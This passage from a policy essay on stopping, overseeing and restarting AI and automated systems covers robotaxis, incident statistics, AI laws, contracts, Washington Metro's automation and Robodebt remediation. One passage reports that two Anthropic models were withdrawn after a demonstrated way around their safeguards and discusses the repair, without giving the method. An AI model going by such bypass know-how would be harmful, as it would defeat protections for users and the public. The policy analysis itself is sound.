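These problems also occur outside major emergencies. According to GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation, San Francisco bus drivers have reported more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and Cummings estimates that each hold-up takes about 20 minutes to resolve.

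An operator that doesn't pay for such delays will tend to keep too few spare workers. A city could charge for them if state law allows. At $100 a minute, the hotline calls in December would have cost Waymo $15,600, which probably wouldn't change a large company's staffing. A useful fee would reflect the harm from a delayed ambulance or bus as well as the dispatcher's wages.

SFMTA instead asked the commission to work with the state's motor vehicle department to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and to make operators test those plans with public agencies if asked. It also wanted operators to update the plans as their fleets grow. This seems a better way than a fee to prevent rare disasters, since an operator might not be billed until a disaster happened.

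### How many people to keep ready

A city can estimate how much human fallback it needs by starting with the time a stopped unit can safely wait. Let $T$ be that time in minutes. Rearranging the formula for the longest wait gives

$$n \ge \frac{\lambda}{\mu} \times \frac{D}{D+T}$$

To handle a surge of 100 requests a minute for an hour, an operator needs 97 workers if each car can wait two minutes, 86 if each can wait ten minutes, and 50 if each can wait an hour. Programming cars to reach a parking space before they need help can therefore reduce the staff needed by nearly half.

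The operator should choose $\lambda$ based on events that could affect many units at once, such as a power cut, a flood, a crowd or a bad software update, because average demand is of little use here. The operator should then count only the workers who would actually be available. Waymo's 70 remote workers served cars in several cities, so a storm over two of those cities could double the demand on the workers.

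Remote workers can't help with every car, so the operator also needs crews who can go to the street. Suppose 63 cars need retrieval and each one takes a crew 40 minutes, including travel. Ten crews would need four hours and 40 minutes. Finishing within an hour would take 63 crews, because no crew could retrieve a second car in time. The estimate for San Francisco could be lower, because some of the 63 or so cars were already parked out of the way, or higher, because crews have to drive through the same congestion. The Wuhan robotaxis may have needed even more help in the street, if a lost connection stopped them.

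An emergency can increase demand for a service and disable its AI system at the same time. A call centre might normally get 100 calls an hour, of which an AI agent handles 40 and staff handle 60. If a blackout increases the total to 140 and disables the agent, staff have to take all 140 calls, more than twice their usual number. A centre that planned only for the loss of the agent would have prepared its staff for 100 calls an hour.

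## Who may order a stop

Whoever controls a system's switch, password or power supply can stop it, but someone else may have the authority to order a stop. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo could take its cars off the streets, and the mayor texted and phoned the company to ask it to do so. A technician with a key to every signal cabinet could set all of a city's signals to flashing, but might lose their job for it. San Diego's mayor had the authority to order the streetlight cameras off, but city staff needed outside companies to carry out the order.

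| Who | Usual source of authority | What they can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's staff | Job duties or an emergency procedure | The system they run | Fear of blame |
| Vendor | Control of its own service | The service, for every customer | Loses money by stopping |
| City | Contracts and emergency powers | Systems it buys, and sometimes traffic in one area | Little power over private fleets |
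| State or national regulator | Permits and safety law | A fleet or a product | Often acts only after harm |
| Court | A lawsuit | Whatever the order names | Slow, and someone has to sue |
| Residents | Complaint rights or a public stop button | Usually one decision or one machine | No power over the whole system |

The authority to order a stop is most useful to the people who notice a problem first. In California's petroleum refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge may order one, according to *The Law of Stop*. A federal workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the employer and staff and recommend that the government seek a court order.

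A city could give a night-shift dispatcher similar authority over its AI phone agent. If the agent takes 40 calls an hour and the dispatcher needs an hour to reach a manager, 40 more callers may get bad advice in the meantime. The dispatcher also has to know that nobody will punish a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary. If a 2% chance of a fault justifies a stop, as many as 49 in 50 justified stops will be false alarms.

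### What has stopped harmful AI systems

In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Oren Perez studies what ended past AI incidents. The AI Incident Database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez set aside 80 to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 under the same rules. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of these, leaving 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining incidents, or 80%. The other 241 ended as follows.

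| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 | 13% |

The rarest kind of stop was the built-in cutoff, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch". Companies stopped systems most often. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist posts. Agencies and courts together stopped 99 of the 1,213 systems, about 8%.

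Court orders often came late or covered only part of the problem. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. An Australian court set aside one person's debt from the government's automated "robodebt" system, but the government had already stopped raising debts that way. Compliance with a court order can also be hard to check. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on facial recognition in its stores and had to delete the models it had built from customers' pictures, but the proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement.

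The database contains only publicly reported incidents, and a switch that works before anyone gets hurt rarely makes the news. Built-in cutoffs may therefore be much more common than these figures suggest, and the share of dangerous systems that keep running may be lower than four in five.

Deciding what counts as a stop is also hard. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping centre ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The centre withdrew its robots within days, but under Perez's rules a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 does count, although one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian. A stricter or looser definition of a stop would change the 80% figure.

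In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two coders always agree, was only 0.46, though it tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez settled the disagreements using fixed rules and personal review. When the rules gave no answer, Perez favoured counting a stop; the opposite choice would have raised the share of incidents without a stop to about 86%. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

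### Missing authority and missing technology

The models also classified each incident by whether anyone could have stopped the system. They classified none as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. Of the other 632, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology.

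These judgements are less reliable, because the models agreed on only 60% of them (kappa 0.32). The main difficulty was cases where an operator could have switched off its own system but had no duty to do so. One model might code such a case as having a stop available, and another as having nobody with the authority to compel one. The models disagreed in this way in 273 of the 972 incidents.

COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, shows why. Perez classes it as a case of missing authority because nobody had set up an institution to review, suspend or withdraw it. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but the courts that heard challenges left it in use. Wisconsin's supreme court, for example, let judges keep using it at sentencing as long as they observed certain cautions. Arguably, the court had the authority it needed and chose not to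 use it. The Dutch probation service is a clearer case of unused authority. It could have suspended OXREC as soon as inspectors found the defects, but it delayed because it feared the disruption.

The figure of 506 also depends heavily on deepfakes. Perez's rules class harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, because the victims' main problem is that no one has a duty to remove it. Perez tested the effect of this rule by reversing the classification in the 78 cases where it had settled a disagreement between the models. That lowered authority's share of the gaps by at most 12 percentage points, from 80% to 68%.

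The test covers only a small part of the rule's effect, because the models also applied the rule when they agreed. Claude's explanations cite the rule in 331 of the 506 cases, Codex's in 322, and both models' in 249. If technology was the real gap in those 249 cases, authority's share falls to 41%. If you leave those cases out, it is 67%. The 67% figure is more relevant to cities because they rarely operate systems that spread deepfakes.

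A breakdown by type of harm is more useful still. The last row overlaps with the others.

| Kind of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Any harm by a system acting largely on its own | 5 | 30 |

Perez did not plan this comparison in advance, some of the numbers are small, and the models were least consistent when judging autonomy and type of harm. But the difference is large and makes sense. Anyone who runs a fraud score can take it offline, so the hard part is finding someone with the power and the motive to order that. A regulator may have full authority over a robotaxi, but if the car can't recognise a child in the road, an order to stop will come too late.

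### Stop powers in AI law

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. These are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of Chinese rules and a California law on labelling AI content. The count is a poor guide to how many governments can order a stop, because 13 of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots. The survey also leaves out vehicle codes and other laws on activities that only later came to involve AI, and those may be more useful to a city.

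The AI Act divides the power to stop a high-risk system among several parties:

- Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to let the people overseeing it interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state.
- Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.
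- Article 26(5) requires the deployer, such as a city, to suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions.
- Article 79 lets a national authority order an operator to fix, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the rules. If the operator doesn't act in time, the authority can restrict or ban the system itself.
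- Article 82 covers systems that follow the rules but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers missing paperwork and markings.

Nobody outside the operator can use the stop button. A national authority can stop a running system only by ordering a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling its use. The authority can give the operator up to 15 working days to act. In the hypothetical fraud office with 1,000 claims a week, a faulty score could affect 3,000 claims in that time.

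The deployer's duty is quicker but depends on the deployer's own judgement. A city must rely on the provider's instructions and tests to decide whether its system is dangerous. It also has an incentive to decide that the system is safe, because suspending it would disrupt the city's services.

A city can accidentally become the provider of a vendor's high-risk system by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it. Most of the provider's duties can then pass to the city, although a contract can sometimes allocate them differently. After such a transfer, the vendor mainly owes the city information, technical access and other help, even if only the vendor can switch off the model.

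An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties on providers and deployers to 2 December 2027 for systems used on their own and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Perez, Articles 82 and 83 apply from 2 August 2026, so authorities may have the power to enforce the rules on high-risk systems before most of those rules apply.

Korea has the most direct emergency power. The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent death or injury, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a system may not have one when an agency requests a shutdown. No agency has the lead, so two could give conflicting orders. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to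 stop breaking its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, while deployers and users must report the incident and help. State agencies can order a suspension when necessary. For systems already running when the law took effect, the responsible authority can also act before an incident if it finds a risk of serious harm. This power lasts for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

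The United States has no federal law of this kind. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill two House members introduced in July 2026, would let the homeland security secretary order a large developer to slow, suspend or shut down its AI after certain incidents. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill would also direct the secretary to consider requiring developers to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, which would matter to a city whose phone agent ran on the developer's model.

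Under California's labelling law, if a licensee changes an AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. City attorneys have the unusual power to sue a licensee who keeps using the system after that. They cannot use this power to stop a chatbot that gives wrong answers if it correctly labels them as AI-generated.

### California's emergency zones for driverless cars

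In California, local emergency response officials can order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area by sending the company an electronic "geofencing message". The company has two minutes to pass the instruction on to its cars, according to the vehicle code published by FindLaw. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that the state may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars don't comply. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

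A California State Assembly committee analysis of the original bill lists a collision and an obstructed road among the reasons for sending a message. Under the bill, officials would tell the company as soon as practicable when the emergency is over, and companies would give officials, on request, the information they need to send messages. A city should request this information well before an emergency and find out whether one message can reach every company, because a dispatcher who has to send four during a fire may forget one.

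The company has two minutes to instruct its cars, but the cars may take much longer to leave. If officials had closed the whole blackout area in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars might have had to leave through intersections with dark signals, which is where they got stuck. Cars that had parked safely might also have had to drive again. The power is better suited to a few blocks around a fire than to a third of a city. For a large area, officials would do better to keep new cars out and let those inside park, if the law and the company's software allow it.

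California also requires some of the technology needed to use this authority. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, so long holds like those San Francisco's dispatchers faced during the blackout would break the rule. The cars must have an override that lets police and firefighters immobilise or move them, and companies must train crews to use it. The state's motor vehicle department, the DMV, will not renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the override requirements.

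The overrides may still be unreliable, given the reports of failures on the Fourth of July, three days after the emergency provisions took effect. A car with a dead battery or a crowd around it can't leave when ordered to. This fits Perez's finding that physical systems usually lack the means to stop safely, and suggests the state should test the overrides itself instead of relying on a company's certificate.

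The DMV decides on longer restrictions. It can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. These powers are better than suspension alone, because the department can order a degraded mode before a problem is serious enough to justify a full stop. It can also suspend permits, as it did with Cruise's in October 2023 after one of the company's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian.

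Texas also gives the main powers to the state. EMS1 reports on the state's 2026 licensing rules, and *The Law of Stop* notes that the Texas transport code also requires the responsible department to restrict, suspend or cancel a driverless vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not in a safe condition. This power may not cover the incidents that led to the new rules, because a car in good condition can still block an ambulance.

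### Montana's missing shutdown duty

Montana considered a shutdown requirement for AI that controls power, water and other critical infrastructure, then removed it from the bill. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, anyone using AI to control such a facility would have had to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Under an early text from the Montana Legislature (2025), operators would also have had to consider what a shutdown might disrupt, test a fallback plan for running the facility without AI, and review the plan every year.

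Montana's governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. Its title still reads "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure" on Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). But Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires only that the operator write a reasonable risk-management policy after putting the AI to use. The operator must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the state law.

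A utility that followed NIST's framework in full would have a way to disengage or deactivate a failing system. Montana's law doesn't require this, since the utility only has to consider the framework. The timing is also a problem, because it is much easier to install a manual valve or keep the old control panel while building the system than to add them later. A city-owned utility could adopt the deleted requirements as its own policy, and the annual test would probably be the most valuable of them.

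### What a city can secure by contract

A city that buys an AI system can write its own stop authority into the contract. The disputes over cameras in San Diego, Evanston and Grass Valley suggest several terms:

- The city may suspend the system at any time, without first proving a breach or ending the contract.
- The vendor must carry out a suspension within a stated time, even if the two sides disagree about money.
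- The city has its own means of disconnecting the system and tests it before the system goes live.
- Nobody may repair, replace or reconnect a suspended unit without the city's written approval.
- The city keeps access to its data during a suspension and after the contract ends.
- The vendor's suppliers must also act on the city's order.

If a vendor's phone agent uses another company's model, the city's contract with the vendor gives the city no direct power over the model's supplier. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on technical access and assistance, so that the provider can comply with the Act. It does not say what either must do for the other when someone has to stop the system.

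The price of a suspension affects how much evidence the city needs before it acts. Suppose a city would have to pay $145,500 to stop a system, as Evanston might to end its contract, and would avoid a $500,000 loss if the system were faulty. Under the cost rule for triggers, it should wait until it is about 23% sure of a fault. If it can suspend the system for $5,000, the threshold falls to 1%. A vendor will probably charge more for a contract that allows cheap suspensions, but the extra cost may well be worth it for a system that can do serious harm.

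A city can also use contracts to get evidence about a system. Perez proposes giving deployers a legal right to see the provider's testing records, which the AI Act currently makes available only to authorities. A city could ask for those records as a condition of purchase. It could also ask the vendor to report faults that other customers find, because a defect in one city's copy is probably in every copy.

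A small city may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms, but several cities could agree on the same terms and refuse to buy without them. A purchase contract doesn't cover systems the city doesn't buy, such as a private robotaxi fleet. To stop those, the city needs authority under state law.

### Local powers and uniform state rules

The best argument for letting cities order a stop is that they often see the trouble first. On the day of the blackout, a San Francisco fire crew found a Waymo car in its way hours before the company suspended rides. A state official in another city would have had to hear about it from someone else. Cities also suffer much of the harm when a system fails, so they have more reason than a distant regulator to act.

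Uniform rules also have advantages. If each city where Waymo operates set its own limits on speed, fleet size and driving in rain, a car might be legal at the start of a trip and illegal halfway through. Stopping at the city boundary to comply could cause a crash. Few cities employ anyone who can judge whether a software fault makes a whole fleet dangerous, but a state can hire one team to do this for all its cities. Local officials may also face pressure to stop a useful service for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting taxi drivers.

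California's arrangement seems sensible because it divides authority by how long a stop lasts and how large an area it covers. Local officials can clear an emergency zone, and the state decides on permits and lasting restrictions. A mistaken local order therefore does limited damage. But the arrangement leaves a gap for problems that fall short of an emergency, such as cars that keep blocking the same bus route. State law could fill part of that gap by giving cities the right to submit evidence to the DMV and get a decision within, say, ten days.

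Whoever orders a stop should define it narrowly. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order, calling it "a blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and objecting that the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second order with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt. In the meantime, some rigs left the Gulf of Mexico.

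The same objection is weaker against an order covering a robotaxi fleet, because the cars run the same software and can share a defect, like the one behind the San Antonio flood incident. Even then, an order keeping the cars off flooded roads would have been easier to defend than one that also banned them on dry days. Perez suggests that emergency orders should identify the activity they stop, give reasons, allow a quick appeal and expire soon unless the authority shows again that they are necessary.

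### Powers for residents

Residents have very little authority over a system as a whole. Their rights can correct a single decision but leave the system running. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, people will have a right to know that a high-risk system helped decide their case, and often to an explanation. They can also complain to a national authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. From January 2027, Colorado will let people ask for a human to review certain harmful decisions, where this is commercially reasonable.

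Perez thinks this is usually right, because someone who has lost a benefit wants it back and doesn't need the model to stop. Stopping the model makes sense when its errors are systematic. But a single resident can't tell whether an error is systematic, and an office that handles each complaint separately may not notice either. If 30 families successfully appeal against the same fraud score in a month, someone should have to decide whether to suspend the score.

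Mushkani would go further and let a civic board that includes community members put a system on hold for up to 30 days. The board doesn't run the system, so it has less reason to defend it. But people could seek holds for their own benefit. If a new signal controller shortened journeys across the city but sent more cars down one street, residents of that street could ask for a hold, which would bring back the old timings and move the traffic to their neighbours. If the board could renew the hold without new evidence, 12 consecutive 30-day holds would amount to nearly a year's ban.

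Counting complaints favours whichever group is best organised. People whose benefits have stopped may be too busy or frightened to complain. A board should therefore check a random sample of cases, including people who never complained. It should also measure how a hold would affect everyone, including people on the next street if the hold would move traffic there.

Operators and vendors can act strategically too. San Diego's camera vendor, Ubicquia, refused one of the city's requests, citing an unpaid bill. A city department that has publicly praised its new system may find reasons to keep it running. The risk of misuse is therefore a reason to limit everyone who can order a stop, rather than to exclude only residents.

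A reasonable compromise is to let residents force a quick decision on whether to suspend a system, but not dictate the outcome. For example, if a complaint includes credible evidence of continuing harm, the operator could have five days to suspend the system or explain publicly why it hasn't. If it does neither, the board could order a short suspension. Where the harm is hard to reverse, as when a faulty score cuts off families' income, the operator should pause the harmful action as soon as the complaint arrives and use the five days to investigate.

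The rule should be simpler when there is immediate physical danger. Perez would require a clearly marked manual control on equipment that AI operates, so that anyone present could start a safe stop without a password or training. Someone who sees a robotic cleaning machine rolling towards a child in a station can't wait for a board to meet. People may press the button unnecessarily, but that usually just stops one machine for a few minutes.

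## When a stopped system may restart

A restart condition is what an operator must show before a stopped or downgraded system returns to normal operation. A cleared alarm is not enough, because the fallback may have removed the symptom without fixing the fault. If a city replaces a chatbot that gives wrong answers with a menu written by staff, the number of wrong answers falls to zero that day, but the chatbot hasn't improved. Setting a separate threshold for restarting has the same weakness if it uses the same monitor.

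An alarm can also clear because the event that set it off has ended. The day after the San Francisco blackout, Waymo resumed service in areas where power had returned, but restored power doesn't change what the cars will do in the next blackout.

A city could require the following before a system with serious consequences returns:

1. The operator has found the cause.
2. The repaired system handles the recorded incident correctly, along with variations on it.
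3. The system has run on live data for a while without controlling anything.
4. It returns first to a small area or group, and everyone knows in advance which results would end the trial.
5. The order keeping the system off has an expiry date, and so does permission for a partial return.
6. Someone who did not run the failed system makes the decision.

*The Law of Stop* surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and policies and found that none fully explains when a stopped system may resume.

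The second condition requires a record of what the system received, which version was running and what it did. It also requires variations of the recorded case, because a machine-learning system can learn to handle that case without learning the general lesson. A car retrained on video of the San Antonio flood should also stop for water at night, on a slower road and when following another car.

### Running without control

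In shadow mode, a system receives live data and records what it would do, while people or a simpler system make the real decisions. The operator then compares the two sets of decisions. Staff shouldn't see the shadow system's recommendations, because they may start to follow them, which would make the system look more accurate than it is.

A clean record in shadow mode is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a system makes $n$ independent decisions, each with probability $p$ of a serious error. The chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

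$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a fraud office with 1,000 claims a week runs a repaired score in shadow mode for three weeks and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or one wrong decision a week. The trial also depends on the office being able to recognise an error, which may take months of investigation.

Shadow mode can't show how the world would respond to the system either. A signal controller might recommend a longer green for a main road, but because the recommendation doesn't change the real lights, nobody can see the queue the longer green would have caused on the side street. A simulation can help, but eventually the operator has to let the system act somewhere.

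### Washington's trains

Washington's Metro took fifteen and a half years to bring back automatic train operation, the conventional automation that drives trains and stops them at platforms. A separate part of the control system, automatic train protection, keeps trains apart by setting a speed limit for each one. This protection is the same whether a person or the computer is driving, according to the *Rail Operations and Safety Update* (2024) from WMATA, which runs Metro.

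This protection failed in the 2009 crash near Fort Totten station. The NTSB found that faulty track circuit modules had left a train undetected, so the system could not send the train behind it the speed commands needed to keep a safe distance. The collision killed nine people, and emergency crews took 52 to hospital.

Metro soon switched to manual driving, but drivers still relied on the protection system that had failed. Investigators later found that automatic operation was not at fault, but Metro left it off while dealing with other safety problems, according to Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024).

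METRO Magazine reported that the first two replacement modules at Fort Totten showed anomalies similar to those in the suspect parts, so Metro had to install another pair. A suitable test would have identified the faulty circuit before the crash, according to RT&S's *NTSB cites track circuit failure and WMATA’s lack of safety culture*. Metro later replaced one generation of track circuits with a newer model.

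Manual running was expensive and created safety problems. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) estimated that automatic operation at the trains' original design speeds would save about $7 million in the 2026 financial year. At that rate, fifteen and a half years of manual running would have cost over $100 million, although the true figure depends on each year's service levels and prices. Before automatic operation returned, WMATA also reported that drivers were increasingly passing red signals and opening doors on the wrong side.

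Metro brought back automatic doors first, on the Red Line in December 2023 and everywhere else by July 2024. It then tested automatic driving across more than 3,500 station stops, using over a quarter of its fleet, and no train passed a red signal. Drivers took a two-day course with four hours in a simulator and had to score 100% on an assessment.

The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent body that can suspend service and remove equipment, then had to agree to the restart. According to WMSC (2026), its agreement meant that Metro had followed its own safety certification process. This finding is narrower than a judgment that the trains were safe. The commission agreed to automatic service only on the Red Line, where it began on 15 December 2024. A driver stayed in the cab and took over in bad weather, when trains in both directions shared a track, and near track workers.

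The trains soon began to overrun stations, which means that they stopped beyond the end of the platform.

| Period | Overruns, Red Line in automatic | Overruns, manual driving systemwide |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 24 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 24 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 25 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 13 | 17 |

Trains overran 212 of 674,249 automatic stops, or about 1 in 3,200. The whole system had 144 overruns in 2023, according to WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*. If trains made as many stops in 2023 as in 2025 (1.15 million a month), the 2023 rate was about 1 in 96,000.

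The tests were far too small to reveal this. At a rate of 1 in 3,200, you would expect about one overrun in 3,500 stops. To be reasonably sure that the new rate was no higher than the old one, Metro would have needed about 288,000 stops without an overrun. Only passenger service could provide that many, so the limited return to service was an essential part of the test.

It also revealed several causes. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) reports that WMATA suspected one cause was drivers' use of two buttons, one of which cancelled a station stop. At Judiciary Square station, WMATA blamed false detection of the track markers that help trains stop in the right place. The fault affected only its 7000-series cars.

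In April 2025, the commission refused to let automatic driving expand to the Green and Yellow lines because Metro couldn't say whether the overruns were isolated or systemic. Later that month, Metro learned that its 2024 software change to prevent overruns on the 7000-series cars had been compromised. The commission then asked for a committee to review every overrun, a schedule for finishing the repair and a schedule for disabling the cancel button (WMSC, 2025). The commission agreed to the expansion on 20 May, after Metro responded and showed that key parts of the software change were still in place.

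WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025) reports that Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, argued that overruns were a reliability problem and "not a safety issue". Metro pointed to two other transit agencies that don't track overruns as safety events, but both have platforms at least two cars longer than their usual trains. Most Metro trains are as long as the platform, so a train that overruns may be unable to let passengers out in an emergency. The commission also worried about trains hitting track workers. Metro had a better answer to that concern, since workers' main protections don't depend on who is driving and trains switch to manual near them.

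The refusal delayed the Green Line's start by about six weeks, from 13 April to 23 May. Even if the delay had held up all of the $7 million in annual savings, it would have cost less than $1 million. The two lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days or so, compared with 40 on the Red Line, though they carry different numbers of trains. The delay therefore seems to have been worthwhile.

The remaining lines followed on 15 June 2025, and overruns rose again. A year later, WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) reported an average of 7.5 a day, or over 2,700 a year, about 19 times the 2023 total. In June 2026, commissioners heard that new software for the 7000-series cars was helping, but they doubted it would prevent every overrun (WMSC (2026)).

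The same WMATA update reports that the operating cost per mile fell from $13.25 to $12.38 and the average trip became a minute and a half shorter. It also reports that no train in automatic mode had passed a red signal since the systemwide return. In manual mode, drivers had passed three in under four months while the Red Line was automatic. That suggests about a dozen a year across the system, so a year with none is good evidence of an improvement, even though drivers still take over in some of the hardest conditions.

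On balance, Metro was right to restart, and probably should have done so years earlier. But its permission to run each line has no obvious deadline for fixing the overruns. The commission expects Metro to address them before seeking approval for the whole system, although trains already run automatically on every line. An expiry date would have given Metro a stronger reason to finish the work.

WMATA is considering running Red Line trains with nobody in the cab from 2033, according to Infobae's *Algunos sistemas de transporte público de EEUU están considerando operar trenes* (2026). The record so far isn't enough to justify this on its own, because drivers have been taking over whenever conditions were difficult.

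### Cruise's suspended permits

The robotaxi company Cruise never completed a comparable return to service in California. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars, which hit her and dragged her 20 feet. On 24 October, the California DMV announced that it had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

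For its second reason, the department said that Cruise had not at first provided complete video of the incident. A Cruise spokesperson said the company had shared the material proactively and swiftly, according to *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns*. A regulator that can't trust the record of an incident can't tell whether a repair would have prevented it. Restart conditions should therefore require the operator to hand over the full record, preferably from equipment whose recordings it can't edit.

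The suspension had no set length. The department gave Cruise a list of steps for reinstatement and said it would not approve an application until it was satisfied that the company had completed them. This put the burden of proof on Cruise, which is reasonable after a dispute about disclosure. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, so it could gather evidence for a limited return.

Cruise stopped its robotaxi service across the United States. In December 2024, its owner, General Motors, said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension may have contributed to that decision, but California did not permanently ban the company. San Francisco residents could use another robotaxi service while Cruise was off the road, so they lost less than they would have if Cruise had been the only one.

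### Two AI models return in stages

The two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026 returned within three weeks. The US government had acted because someone had demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to block the demonstrated method. According to *The Law of Stop*, access then returned in stages. Perez sees this as a structured reopening based on evidence, something AI laws almost entirely neglect.

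The evidence addressed the second restart condition, but blocking one known method is weak evidence that the system will withstand others. An attacker can change the wording until a request gets through, so this kind of repair needs testing by people trying to defeat it. The government also disclosed no specific national-security finding, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the repair matched the danger.

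A city should run its own checks before reconnecting its phone agent to a restored model. A new filter might block harmless calls, such as one from a resident asking how to report a chemical smell, and the developer may never have tested for that.

### Decisions that remain after a system stops

Repairing and restarting a scoring system does not undo the harm it has already done to people. Their debts, denials and investigations remain until someone finds and reverses them.

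Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how large this job can be. The scheme compared people's welfare payments with their annual income from tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme often spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and received benefits while unemployed for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they earned nothing. The government could then claim a debt that didn't exist, and the person had to find old payslips to disprove it.

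The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019. Six months later, it said it would refund about A$721 million that people had paid on about 470,000 debts, or roughly A$1,500 per debt. The refunds covered debts based wholly or partly on averaged income, so people didn't have to win individual appeals. In 2021, a court approved a settlement that added A$112 million in compensation. Refunds alone could not make up for years of anxiety or for bills people had missed while paying debts they didn't owe.

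A city can prepare for this by recording, for every decision, the score, the version of the software and the data it used. After a fault, staff can work through the following steps:

1. Pause debt collection, benefit cuts and other continuing effects.
2. List every decision the faulty version influenced, including those nobody has challenged.
3. Recalculate the scores and find the cases where a correct score might have changed the outcome.
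4. Reverse clear errors automatically, and have people review the rest, starting with the most serious harm.
5. Send the corrections to every office, court or company that received the original decision.

The third step can save months. If 20,000 people received a score and staff can review 200 cases a week, reviewing everyone takes nearly two years. If recalculation shows that only 1,500 scores crossed the threshold for action, reviewing those takes less than eight weeks. The office should still check a random sample of the others, in case the recalculation missed any cases.

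Reversing every decision is sometimes better than reviewing each case. Suppose a city has 10,000 doubtful debts averaging $1,500, and a quarter of them are genuine. Cancelling them all would give up $3.75 million in genuine debt. Reviewing each one at $400 would cost $4 million and keep the 7,500 people who don't owe the money waiting.

The Dutch formula OXREC made an estimated 9,000 wrong assessments a year. At that rate, it would have assigned the wrong risk category more than 60,000 times between 2018 and 2025. A court can't give back time that someone has already served, so a review should start with people who are still in custody or under supervision.

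The city can restart a repaired system before reversing every old decision, but it should remove the wrong decisions from any data it uses to retrain the system. Otherwise, a model could learn that people wrongly accused of owing money were fraudsters and repeat the mistake.

### Restarting too early or too late

The cost rule for triggers can also show whether another test before a restart is worth the delay. Let $p$ now be the chance that the fault remains, $d$ the chance that the test would catch it, and $F$ the loss from restarting with the fault. Let $c$ be the weekly cost of leaving a sound system off and $t$ the length of the test in weeks. The operator should run the test if

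$$pdF > (1-p)ct$$

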